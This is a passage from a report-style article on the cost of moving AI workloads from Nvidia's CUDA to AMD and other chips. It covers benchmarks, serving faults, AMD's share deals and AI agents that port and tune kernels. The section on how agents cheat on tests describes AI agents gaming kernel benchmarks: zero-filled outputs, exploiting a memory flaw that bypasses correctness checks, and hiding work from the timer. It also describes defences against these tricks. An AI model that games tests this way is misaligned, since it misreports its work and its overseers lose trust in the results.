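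| GPU | Minutes | Speed compared with GB200 | Speed compared with GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 63.5 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 82.2 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| AMD MI355X | 86.8 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| AMD MI350X | 109.0 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The MI355X is a liquid-cooled version of Meta's chip that can use 1,400 watts. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the B200, a close relative of the GB200, and reports a difference of about 5 per cent on this test and on fine-tuning a larger Llama model. That figure is accurate, but the paper omits the GB300, which Nvidia was already selling. Compared with the GB300, r is 0.73, the point at which the hypothetical prices no longer favour AMD. AMD would have to offer a bigger discount against the GB300 than against the GB200.

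Chip makers also prepare for these tests far more carefully than most customers could. AMD's engineers trained in four-bit numbers to gain speed, but the larger Llama model couldn't reach the required accuracy that way. They had to switch it to eight-bit numbers partway through, using a second copy of the parameters kept in ordinary memory. On an image-generating model, they gained 28 per cent by replacing one standard Triton kernel with their own HIP version, so a customer who relied on the portable kernel would have missed that gain.

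AMD entered three of the training tests and, for the first time, included runs on more than one machine. The largest run, a joint entry with Oracle, used 512 of the older MI300X GPUs. In the same round, Microsoft trained a much larger Llama model on 8,192 Nvidia GPUs in about seven minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. In November, Nvidia was again the only company whose chips had results on every test, and its new Vera Rubin system was up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300, according to Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026). AMD had nearly caught up with the B200, but Nvidia's newest system was by then two steps beyond that chip.

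AMD does better at inference. According to StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 Gains*, AMD's MI355X matched or came close to Nvidia's B200 on a Llama model in a spring round of MLPerf's inference tests. It reached 92 to 104 per cent of the speed of the newer B300, depending on how quickly answers had to arrive. In September, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a cluster of 512 MI355Xs came first on the DeepSeek-R1 test. Nvidia's cluster had only 288 GPUs, so the win doesn't show that AMD's GPU was faster.

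In late November AMD said the MI455X had beaten Vera Rubin's published result on this test by up to 30 per cent per GPU and would produce up to 30 per cent more text for the same money (Hart, 2026, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*). This is AMD's own comparison on one model. If it holds more widely, r would be above 1 for the first time against Nvidia's latest chip.

### The same chip, four times as fast in three months

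Most MLPerf results appear months apart, but InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, tests new software continually. Its results show how quickly r can change. In February 2026 it ran Alibaba's model Qwen3.5 on the MI355X four days after the model's release. At 20 tokens a second per user, one GPU could produce 1,259 tokens a second in total. By May the same chip produced 4,861, nearly four times as many, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference*.

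AMD's engineers had written faster kernels for the model, and each copy of it now ran on two or four GPUs instead of eight. At 40 tokens per user, the gain was 19-fold. That figure overstates the improvement, because the old software was already at its limit at that speed. Even so, a company that rejected AMD's chip after measuring r in February would have relied on a number that was out of date by spring.

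Results also depend heavily on the kind of traffic. InferenceX's older tests use prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. SemiAnalysis built a newer test, AgentX, from about three months of its own staff's sessions with coding agents. Shan and colleagues report that a typical AgentX request contains 140,000 tokens and produces an answer of 396. Nearly all of the prompt repeats earlier parts of the session, so a server that has saved its computations from the previous request can skip processing most of the prompt. Performance then depends more on storing and retrieving those computations than on fast arithmetic.

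vLLM's first AgentX result for the model MiniMax M3 on the MI355X gives an idea of this. The server could in theory have reused 96.7 per cent of the text and actually reused 92.1 per cent, with its memory almost full. That means it had to read 7.9 per cent of the text afresh instead of 3.3 per cent, more than twice as much. The engineers decided that another faster kernel might not be the best thing to work on next.

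When AgentX came out in August 2026, Quilici and colleagues judged that Nvidia did very well on many leading models, and that AMD did well on some of them in particular comparisons. By November, according to Koparkar, Nvidia's Vera Rubin led on AgentX too. The August tests did not include AMD's MI455X.

### Why things that work singly fail together

A machine with eight GPUs is too small to serve the largest models efficiently, so companies spread each of these models over many machines. They often use one group of GPUs to process prompts and another to generate answers, which is called disaggregated serving. They may also distribute a model's experts over more GPUs. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 256 experts in each of its main layers. Each GPU has to hold 32 of a layer's experts when there are eight GPUs but only four when there are 64, which leaves memory to serve more users at once.

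Shan and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure that spreading out the experts can multiply output per GPU by up to 2.28. Suppose an AMD chip equals Nvidia's on a single machine, but its software can't use this technique. In Nvidia's best case, r would fall from 1 to 1/2.28, or 0.44, and no plausible discount would make up for that. A good result on one machine is therefore weak evidence of how well a chip will perform in a large service.

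AMD's engineers got most of these techniques working one at a time, but had trouble combining them with each other, with four-bit numbers, or with methods that guess several tokens ahead. Each technique changes where the data is, what format it has, or when a program may safely overwrite it, and the programmers of the other techniques had often assumed these would stay the same. The number of cases to test also grows quickly, and AMD was short of GPUs to test them on. Five techniques that can each be on or off make 32 combinations. With three number formats and four models there are 384, and varying the number of machines adds more.

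vLLM describes one such fault in detail. After a group of GPUs has read a prompt, it sends its stored results to the group that will write the answer. The code for sending them assumed that every layer of a model arranged this data in the same way as the first layer, but MiniMax M3 uses three arrangements. The transfer finished without an error, and the machines produced text at a healthy rate. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model's score was about 0.08 per cent.

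The repair took three changes. First, the engineers worked out the arrangement separately for each layer. Then they made the sender count its writes and keep the memory until all of them had finished. Finally, because two receivers read from the same sender when four GPUs send to eight, they made the sender wait for confirmation from both before reusing the memory.

DeepSeek-R1 had similar trouble on AMD's chips. A disaggregated set-up solved over 95 per cent of the mathematics problems, but until March 2026 it solved almost none when engineers also divided the attention work among the GPUs by request. AMD has fixed that fault. Another fault, which appeared only when the server handled 64 requests at once, cut the score from about 94 to 80 per cent. It remained in July, and AMD had declined to prioritise it.

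Speed tests can easily miss these faults because they measure how fast a model produces words, without checking whether its answers are right. SemiAnalysis found DeepSeek-R1's problems because InferenceX also checks accuracy. A good throughput figure can also hide long waits. vLLM's first disaggregated set-up for MiniMax M3 handled 2,085 tokens a second per GPU, but the median user waited 223 seconds for the first word. After the engineers rearranged the machines and moved to faster software, throughput tripled and the wait fell to 1.3 seconds, although with fewer users at a time.

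AMD has improved here as well. By July 2026, several combinations worked together for DeepSeek-V4, and two models had run correctly with their experts spread across four machines. But Shan and colleagues found that each new model or network still tended to need special treatment, and that no software for the MI455X could yet spread experts over many machines. Nvidia's customers also encounter bugs, but usually after many other companies have tried the same combination. Someone who moves to AMD's chips has to test their exact set-up and retest it after every update, which makes m larger than a single-machine trial would suggest.

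### Is AMD paying its customers to switch?

In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. Meta later got a similar deal. Shan and colleagues estimate that if these customers buy enough chips and AMD's share price reaches $600, the shares could be worth close to 105 per cent of what the customers pay for the chips. At $600 each, OpenAI's shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD has also invested in Anthropic, which plans to install two gigawatts of AMD's chips.

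The shares may be a way to cover new customers' switching costs, which a large entrant has to do under Farrell and Klemperer's theory. In the break-even rule, the shares lower the rival chip's price, p(A). If they halved the invented price of $2.20, the chip would break even at a relative speed of 0.37 instead of 0.73. At a relative speed of r = 0.9, a company would need 225 GPUs to justify the move, instead of 720.

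The amounts are much too large to be payment for porting alone. Even if OpenAI's port cost a hundred times the rough figure of $29 million for Meta's, that would be about 3 per cent of $96 billion. Meta had been using AMD's chips for inference since 2024, before AMD offered it any shares. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which needs compensation for moving to CUDA, so a chip maker can evidently have other reasons to invest in its customers.

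One reason for giving the buyers shares is that a very large buyer expects a very large discount, and shares let AMD give one without spending cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each of their shares then represents a smaller part of the company, but the buyers receive most of the new shares only if AMD's value has risen a lot. The deals also give OpenAI and Meta a reason to help fix AMD's software, and AMD can use their orders to reserve factory capacity and memory years ahead. The buyers are also taking a risk on the MI455X, AMD's first system built as a complete rack, which was proving hard to manufacture in July.

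AMD is probably paying mainly for volume and early commitment to that system, with switching costs as a small part of the price. Smaller companies get no shares when they buy or rent the chips. They may still benefit from the deals, because Meta has contributed its improvements to PyTorch, Triton and ROCm, where anyone can use them.

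## From 2025: AI agents port and tune the code

Most of the cost of leaving CUDA is engineers' time, and since 2025 AI agents have taken over a growing part of the work. An agent here is a language model that uses tools such as a compiler and decides what to do next based on the results. Google's agent for Arm could stop once a program built and passed its tests, but an agent that writes kernels also has to make them fast.

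### How an agent improves a kernel

The agent repeats a short cycle:

1. It writes a kernel or edits an existing one.
2. It compiles the kernel and fixes any errors.
3. It runs the kernel on test inputs and compares the output with a trusted reference, usually a plain PyTorch version.
4. It times the kernel on the chip.
5. It reads a profile, a record of where the time went, and uses it to choose the next change.

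AMD's *GEAK V3*, which describes the company's own kernel agent, includes an example of an MI300X kernel that handles four-bit numbers. Four bits can represent very few values, so each block of numbers shares a power-of-two scale. The original kernel found the scale's exponent by taking the base-2 logarithm of the largest number in the block, rounding it down and subtracting 2. If the largest number was 10, the logarithm was 3.32 and the exponent was 3 − 2 = 1.

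GPUs calculate logarithms fairly slowly, and this one was unnecessary. A 32-bit floating-point number already stores its rounded-down logarithm, with 127 added. For 10, the stored value is 130. The agent changed the kernel to read this value and subtract 129, which also gives 1. This and two other changes cut the typical time from 0.268 to 0.137 milliseconds. Specialists have known the trick for decades, but one would have had to find time to look at this kernel.

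### From KernelBench to Meta's KernelEvolve

In February 2025 a group based mainly at Stanford published KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks for testing how well language models write kernels. A hundred tasks consist of a single operation, another hundred chain a few operations together, and fifty are complete models or large parts of them. The model receives PyTorch code and has to replace it with something faster. The score is

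fast(p) = tasks with a correct answer and a speed-up greater than p ÷ all tasks.

With p = 1, a kernel counts if it is correct and faster than PyTorch by any margin. The best models produced such kernels for fewer than a fifth of the tasks at the first attempt. DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch on 36 per cent of the chained tasks with one attempt, and on 72 per cent over ten rounds with feedback from its errors and profiles.

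A year later, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a model for this work, CUDA Agent. It beat PyTorch's compiler, a harder target, on every task in KernelBench's first two groups and on 92 per cent of the large ones, so a benchmark that had been very hard was now nearly solved, at least on Nvidia's chips.

In December 2025, Meta described KernelEvolve, a system it built for chips from several makers. KernelEvolve treats the work as a search. It keeps a record of the versions it has tried, picks a promising one, has a language model write a variation, and scores the result on correctness and speed. It also looks up documents about the target chip and adds the relevant parts to the model's prompt. This matters most for MTIA, Meta's own accelerator, because a language model can't have learned much about it from public code.

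KernelEvolve produced correct answers for all 250 KernelBench tasks. It also wrote 160 of PyTorch's basic operations for each of three hardware platforms, and all 480 versions worked. Meta says development took hours instead of weeks. For a new chip, this coverage may matter more than record speed, because a few missing operations can stop many models from running, as Google found with TorchTPU.

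Meta now uses such agents in production, and they helped with Zhang and colleagues' move to AMD's MI350X.

### AMD's agent starts from slow kernels

GEAK is open source and works on a whole code repository. It first finds the files that affect a kernel, decides how to test it, and records its starting speed. Then it has several agents try different ideas, such as rearranging memory access or changing the number of threads. Each agent works in its own copy of the code. GEAK tests their changes, keeps the best one and starts the next round from there. It also keeps a record of which ideas failed.

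AMD compared GEAK with mini-swe, the simpler coding agent GEAK is based on, on the MI355X. The figures show how many times as fast the kernels ran after each agent's changes, as a geometric mean. FlyDSL is a newer kernel language for AMD's chips.

| Kernel language | Kernels | mini-swe | GEAK v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIP | 16 | 2.11 | 3.02 |
| Triton | 17 | 1.25 | 2.22 |
| FlyDSL | 12 | – | 1.06 |

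GEAK's results varied widely around these averages. It made one HIP kernel, which sorts laser-scanner points into boxes, more than 14 times as fast, largely because the old version had a single thread check every point in turn. It gained only 14 per cent in speed on the four HIP tasks that required changes throughout a repository, but reached 2.78 times the original speed on the eight such Triton tasks.

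Some of the gains carried over to complete services. A better attention kernel let an MI355X system running DeepSeek V4 produce 2.1 times as much text and cut the wait for the first word to about a quarter of what it had been. In an MLPerf entry, better attention code improved performance by 8 to 10 per cent.

All these figures compare new kernels with older ones on AMD's own chips, so a kernel could triple in speed and still be slower than Nvidia's. The old kernels were often poor. In November 2025 Hazy Research (2025), a laboratory at Stanford, found that two standard attention kernels for training on the MI355X reached only 30 and 24 per cent of the best known speed. A threefold gain would have brought them to 90 and 72 per cent. AMD's agent is very good at making improvements that the company's engineers hadn't had time to make.

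### What Anthropic moved in three days

At AMD's conference in July 2026, Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and head of computing, described how one engineer had set Claude to work on an MI355X system and left it running over a weekend. Brown had expected a big project, but by Monday the engineer had a chart showing that the speed of a leading Anthropic model had climbed throughout the weekend. 李's Chinese-language report, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, adds that the job used one rack, supplied by AMD.

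According to Shan and colleagues, Brown's example used a command called `/goal` to give Claude the fixed target of getting Anthropic's internal inference software running on AMD's hardware.

Brown gave investors a more precise account in November, before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview cut the work from up to 12 months to about three days and wrote almost all the kernels. Brown said it did so "with basically no human intervention". The two accounts probably describe the same project, although 李 describes a complete adaptation and the later account is narrower.

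| Part of the move | Position in the November account |
|---|---|
| Prompt processing for one model | Running at a useful speed after about three days |
| Kernels for that job | Mythos wrote or ported nearly all of them |
| Generating answers | Outside the three-day result |
| Training | Outside the three-day result |
| Moving all of Claude's operations | Outside the three-day result |

International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026) reports these limits. Prompt processing was a sensible place to start. A model reads many tokens of a prompt at a time, and the resulting large matrix multiplications keep a GPU busy. When it writes its answer, one or a few tokens at a time, the chip spends much more of its time fetching parameters and stored results from memory. An engineer can also check prompt processing easily by running the same text through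 the same model on an older chip and comparing the numbers.

A first port can be good enough to use and still deliver only about a third of the speed the chip can reach. When vLLM's developers first got MiniMax M3 running on the MI355X, each GPU produced 109 tokens a second in one standard test. Later tuning raised that to 342. Anthropic's curve was rising over the weekend, so Claude had at least begun tuning as well.

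The saving is also hard to apply to other companies. Twelve months is the top of a range for doing the job with people, and Anthropic had unusual advantages. Its engineers had already run Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so they knew which parts of their software depended on the hardware. They also had early access to one of the best coding models. A bank with 50 old CUDA kernels and few tests would have a harder time, even with the same model.

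Anthropic has acted on the result, at least in part. It will begin installing its planned two gigawatts of AMD GPUs in the first half of 2027, according to AMD (2026). Under the agreement, announced in July, the two companies will also use Claude to speed up work on ROCm, and AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. That investment gives both companies a reason to praise the port, but a buyer planning data centres of that size would also need to believe it could move the rest of its software.

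### A software stack for d-Matrix in ten hours

AMD's HIP is so similar to CUDA that agents can reuse most of what they learned about CUDA. Zuhair's *The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA’s CUDA Backend* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ported a set of CUDA code to ROCm in half an hour. Zuhair judges the method better suited to simple kernels than complex ones.

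Chips from the start-up d-Matrix are a harder test, because they do much of their inference arithmetic inside the memory and have far fewer users. The Next Web reported that Jeremy Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher who founded the company Infinity, told Business Insider his team had used agents to build CUDA-like software for d-Matrix in about ten hours. Nixon presented this as evidence that one of Nvidia's main advantages was weakening.

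Ten hours would once have been far too short for even a small part of this work. But that figure doesn't show how fast the software runs or how many models it supports, and "CUDA-like" could mean a compiler with a few dozen operations or something much larger. The d-Matrix project strongly suggests that a small chip maker can now get a first software system cheaply. It is only weak evidence that customers would find that system as reliable as CUDA, whose libraries Nvidia and others have spent nearly twenty years correcting.

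### How agents cheat on tests

An agent that gets credit for passing a test may find a way to pass without doing the work. One KernelBench task multiplies two matrices, keeps only the largest number in each row, subtracts the row's average, and applies an activation function that turns zero into zero. Each row has only one number left, which equals its own average, so the subtraction always gives zero. A kernel that skips the multiplication and fills the output with zeros passes the test and runs extremely fast.

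In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced an agent that it said sped up kernels by 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers found that one of its showcased kernels ran about three times slower than the original. The agent had exploited a memory flaw in the testing code that let some kernels bypass the check for correct answers. Such a flaw can arise when a test calculates the right answer, frees the memory that holds it, and then reuses that memory for the new kernel's output. A kernel that writes nothing can then pass the test because the right answer is still in memory.

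Timing errors can also make a program look faster than it is. A GPU can work through several queues of commands at once. In 2025 the developers of a system called CUDA-L1 found that 82 of its 250 programs had put their work in an extra queue while the test timed only the main one. The timer stopped before these programs had finished, so they looked 18 times as fast.

GEAK guards against some of this by locking the correctness checks, timing method and measure of success before any agent changes the kernel. AMD counts only changes that pass both the checks and the timing run. This stops an agent from making the test easier halfway through, but it doesn't correct a test that was bad from the start. If a project has no tests, GEAK writes some, and a person then needs to read them as carefully as the new kernel.

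Even a genuine improvement can change what a program does. The old laser-scanner kernel stored points in list order until a box was full. In the new version, many threads claim places at the same time, so a full box keeps whichever points arrived first, and the result can change from one run to the next. A test in which no box fills up wouldn't show the difference. This may be harmless for most users, but someone who needs repeatable results should know about it before taking the 14-fold gain. AMD releases GEAK for research and warns against relying on it where safety is at stake.

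Xu Bing, the former Nvidia engineer who sees checking as the bottleneck, expects verification to become Nvidia's next advantage. Some of the serving faults on AMD's chips support his view, because they appeared only when engineers combined features, and testing one kernel at a time would have missed them. Agents can write many more tests than people can, but someone still has to decide what counts as a correct answer for the whole service.

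### Agents need GPUs to test on

An agent needs the target chip to time a kernel. An engineer at AMD used to need a couple of machines to work on large inference systems. According to Shan and colleagues, one engineer may now run dozens of agents, each of which can start dozens more, and all need GPUs for their tests.

Suppose 100 engineers each run 12 agents, and each agent needs two machines with eight GPUs, one to process prompts and one to generate answers. That would occupy

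100 × 12 × 2 × 8 = 19,200 GPUs.

AMD was adding 2,000 MI355Xs for its developers in July and planned to add 6,000 more GPUs later in the year. Agents can take turns using GPUs, since they spend part of their time reasoning and compiling code, but the example shows why Shan and colleagues expect a shortage. The people who build AMD's software could have less GPU capacity for agents than AMD's largest customers.

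Simulation can save some GPU time by ruling out bad arrangements of machines before anyone tries them. It helps less with details the chip's maker hasn't documented. A GPU's fast shared memory is divided into banks, and threads that access different data in the same bank have to take turns. Hazy Research found that AMD's manual for its data-centre chips leaves out important facts about how to avoid this. An agent has to discover these facts as a person would, by running experiments on a real chip.

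Other limits come from how a company works. AMD's *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* concedes that AI "cannot compensate for every underlying process problem" and often exposes them. If approvals take a week, or the test machines keep moving between data centres, a kernel that took an hour to write will still reach customers late. AMD also estimates that an agent creates about four times as much work for ordinary processors as a traditional AI request, because the agent's tools run on those processors.

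### If labour was the barrier

李 argues that CUDA could always be replaced, but that each customer had to pay for months or years of skilled work to do it. That expense protected CUDA, and the protection weakens once an agent can do the work in days. After Brown's July talk, the analyst Austin Lyons declared the era of the CUDA moat over.

There is a good theoretical reason to take this view seriously. Before agents, the only good way for a rival with few users to overcome CUDA's network effect was to hire scarce specialists to write kernels. Now it can spend money and computing time on agents that write them, even before it has a community of developers. KernelEvolve, for example, generated operations for MTIA, a chip that hardly anyone outside Meta has ever programmed.

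Agents can also reduce the yearly upkeep. If a new version of PyTorch breaks a kernel, an agent can start repairing it that night. Lower upkeep may matter more than a cheaper first port in the break-even rule for moving to a rival chip.

Nvidia says its own engineers also use coding agents to build CUDA faster, and that developers rely more on CUDA's libraries every year, The Next Web reports. In March 2026 a team at Nvidia described AVO, an agent that spent seven days tuning attention kernels for the B200. Its kernels beat cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, by up to 3.5 per cent and FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5 per cent. These gains are small next to GEAK's, but they were measured against some of the most carefully tuned code in the world.

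Nvidia also designs its GPUs, processors, network chips and software together, and argues that complex systems benefit from this. An agent that perfects one kernel does little to speed up a service whose GPUs are waiting for data from other machines. To reduce that wait, engineers may have to change the network software, how the model is split across GPUs and sometimes the design of the next chip. Nvidia controls more of these parts than AMD, which has to buy the switches for its new racks from Broadcom.

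### Do agents help the follower more?

Agents probably help AMD more than Nvidia on kernels that already exist, because no kernel can exceed the limits of its chip. Suppose two chips are equally powerful, but Nvidia's software reaches 80 per cent of its chip's limit and AMD's reaches 40 per cent. If each round of agent work halves the remaining shortfall on both sides, the first round raises Nvidia to 90 per cent and AMD to 70 per cent.

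| Round | Nvidia | AMD | AMD's speed relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 95% | 85% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 0.95 |

The numbers are invented, but AMD's software has had this kind of room for improvement. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that one change in vLLM, which corrected how it selected AMD's attention kernel, raised speed from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens a second per user. A 12-fold gain would have been impossible if the code had already been close to the chip's limit. A company catching up to Nvidia can also read the published method for an Nvidia kernel and check its own answers against that kernel's output, whereas Nvidia's engineers often have to invent the method.

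However, both companies have to write new kernels for each new chip. AMD's MI455X needs its own set, and Nvidia releases a new generation about every year. If agents make both companies three times as fast at this work, AMD may stay just as many versions behind, but its customers will wait four months for a kernel that used to take a year.

In June 2026, AMD took the lead in running the model MiniMax M3 on SemiAnalysis's public benchmark within days of the model's release, and Nvidia says it "caught up fast". The episode suggests how quickly the two companies can tune their software for a new model, but it isn't evidence that agents are the reason, because AMD doesn't credit them for its early lead.

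Chris Lattner points out that agents have few public examples of chip software to learn from, and most of those are in CUDA. MultiKernelBench, a 2025 test that covered Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, found that language models did poorly on platforms they had seen less of in training. GEAK's tiny gain in FlyDSL fits this pattern, although those kernels may already have been well tuned.

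The disadvantage doesn't seem permanent. In early 2026, AscendKernelGen tested general-purpose models on complex kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, and none of the attempts compiled. It then trained a model on examples of Ascend programming with the reasoning spelled out. With ten tries at each kernel, this model produced at least one version that compiled for 95.5 per cent of the kernels and at least one correct version for 64.3 per cent. A chip maker can therefore overcome much of the disadvantage by producing good examples itself, which costs far less than waiting for thousands of programmers to write them.

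AMD starts closer to Nvidia than Huawei does because HIP borrows so much from CUDA. Shan and colleagues also think AMD is better placed for agents because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. If a kernel is slow, a customer's agent can read the compiler's code, find out why it chose certain instructions and propose a fix, but it can't look inside Nvidia's cuBLAS. Nvidia's own agents can, so openness helps AMD's customers more than it helps AMD compete directly with Nvidia's engineers.

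A customer that uses agents to switch from Nvidia to AMD can use them again to leave AMD. Cheap porting should therefore push all chip makers to compete harder on price, supply and speed, and AMD has much less profit than Nvidia to give up.
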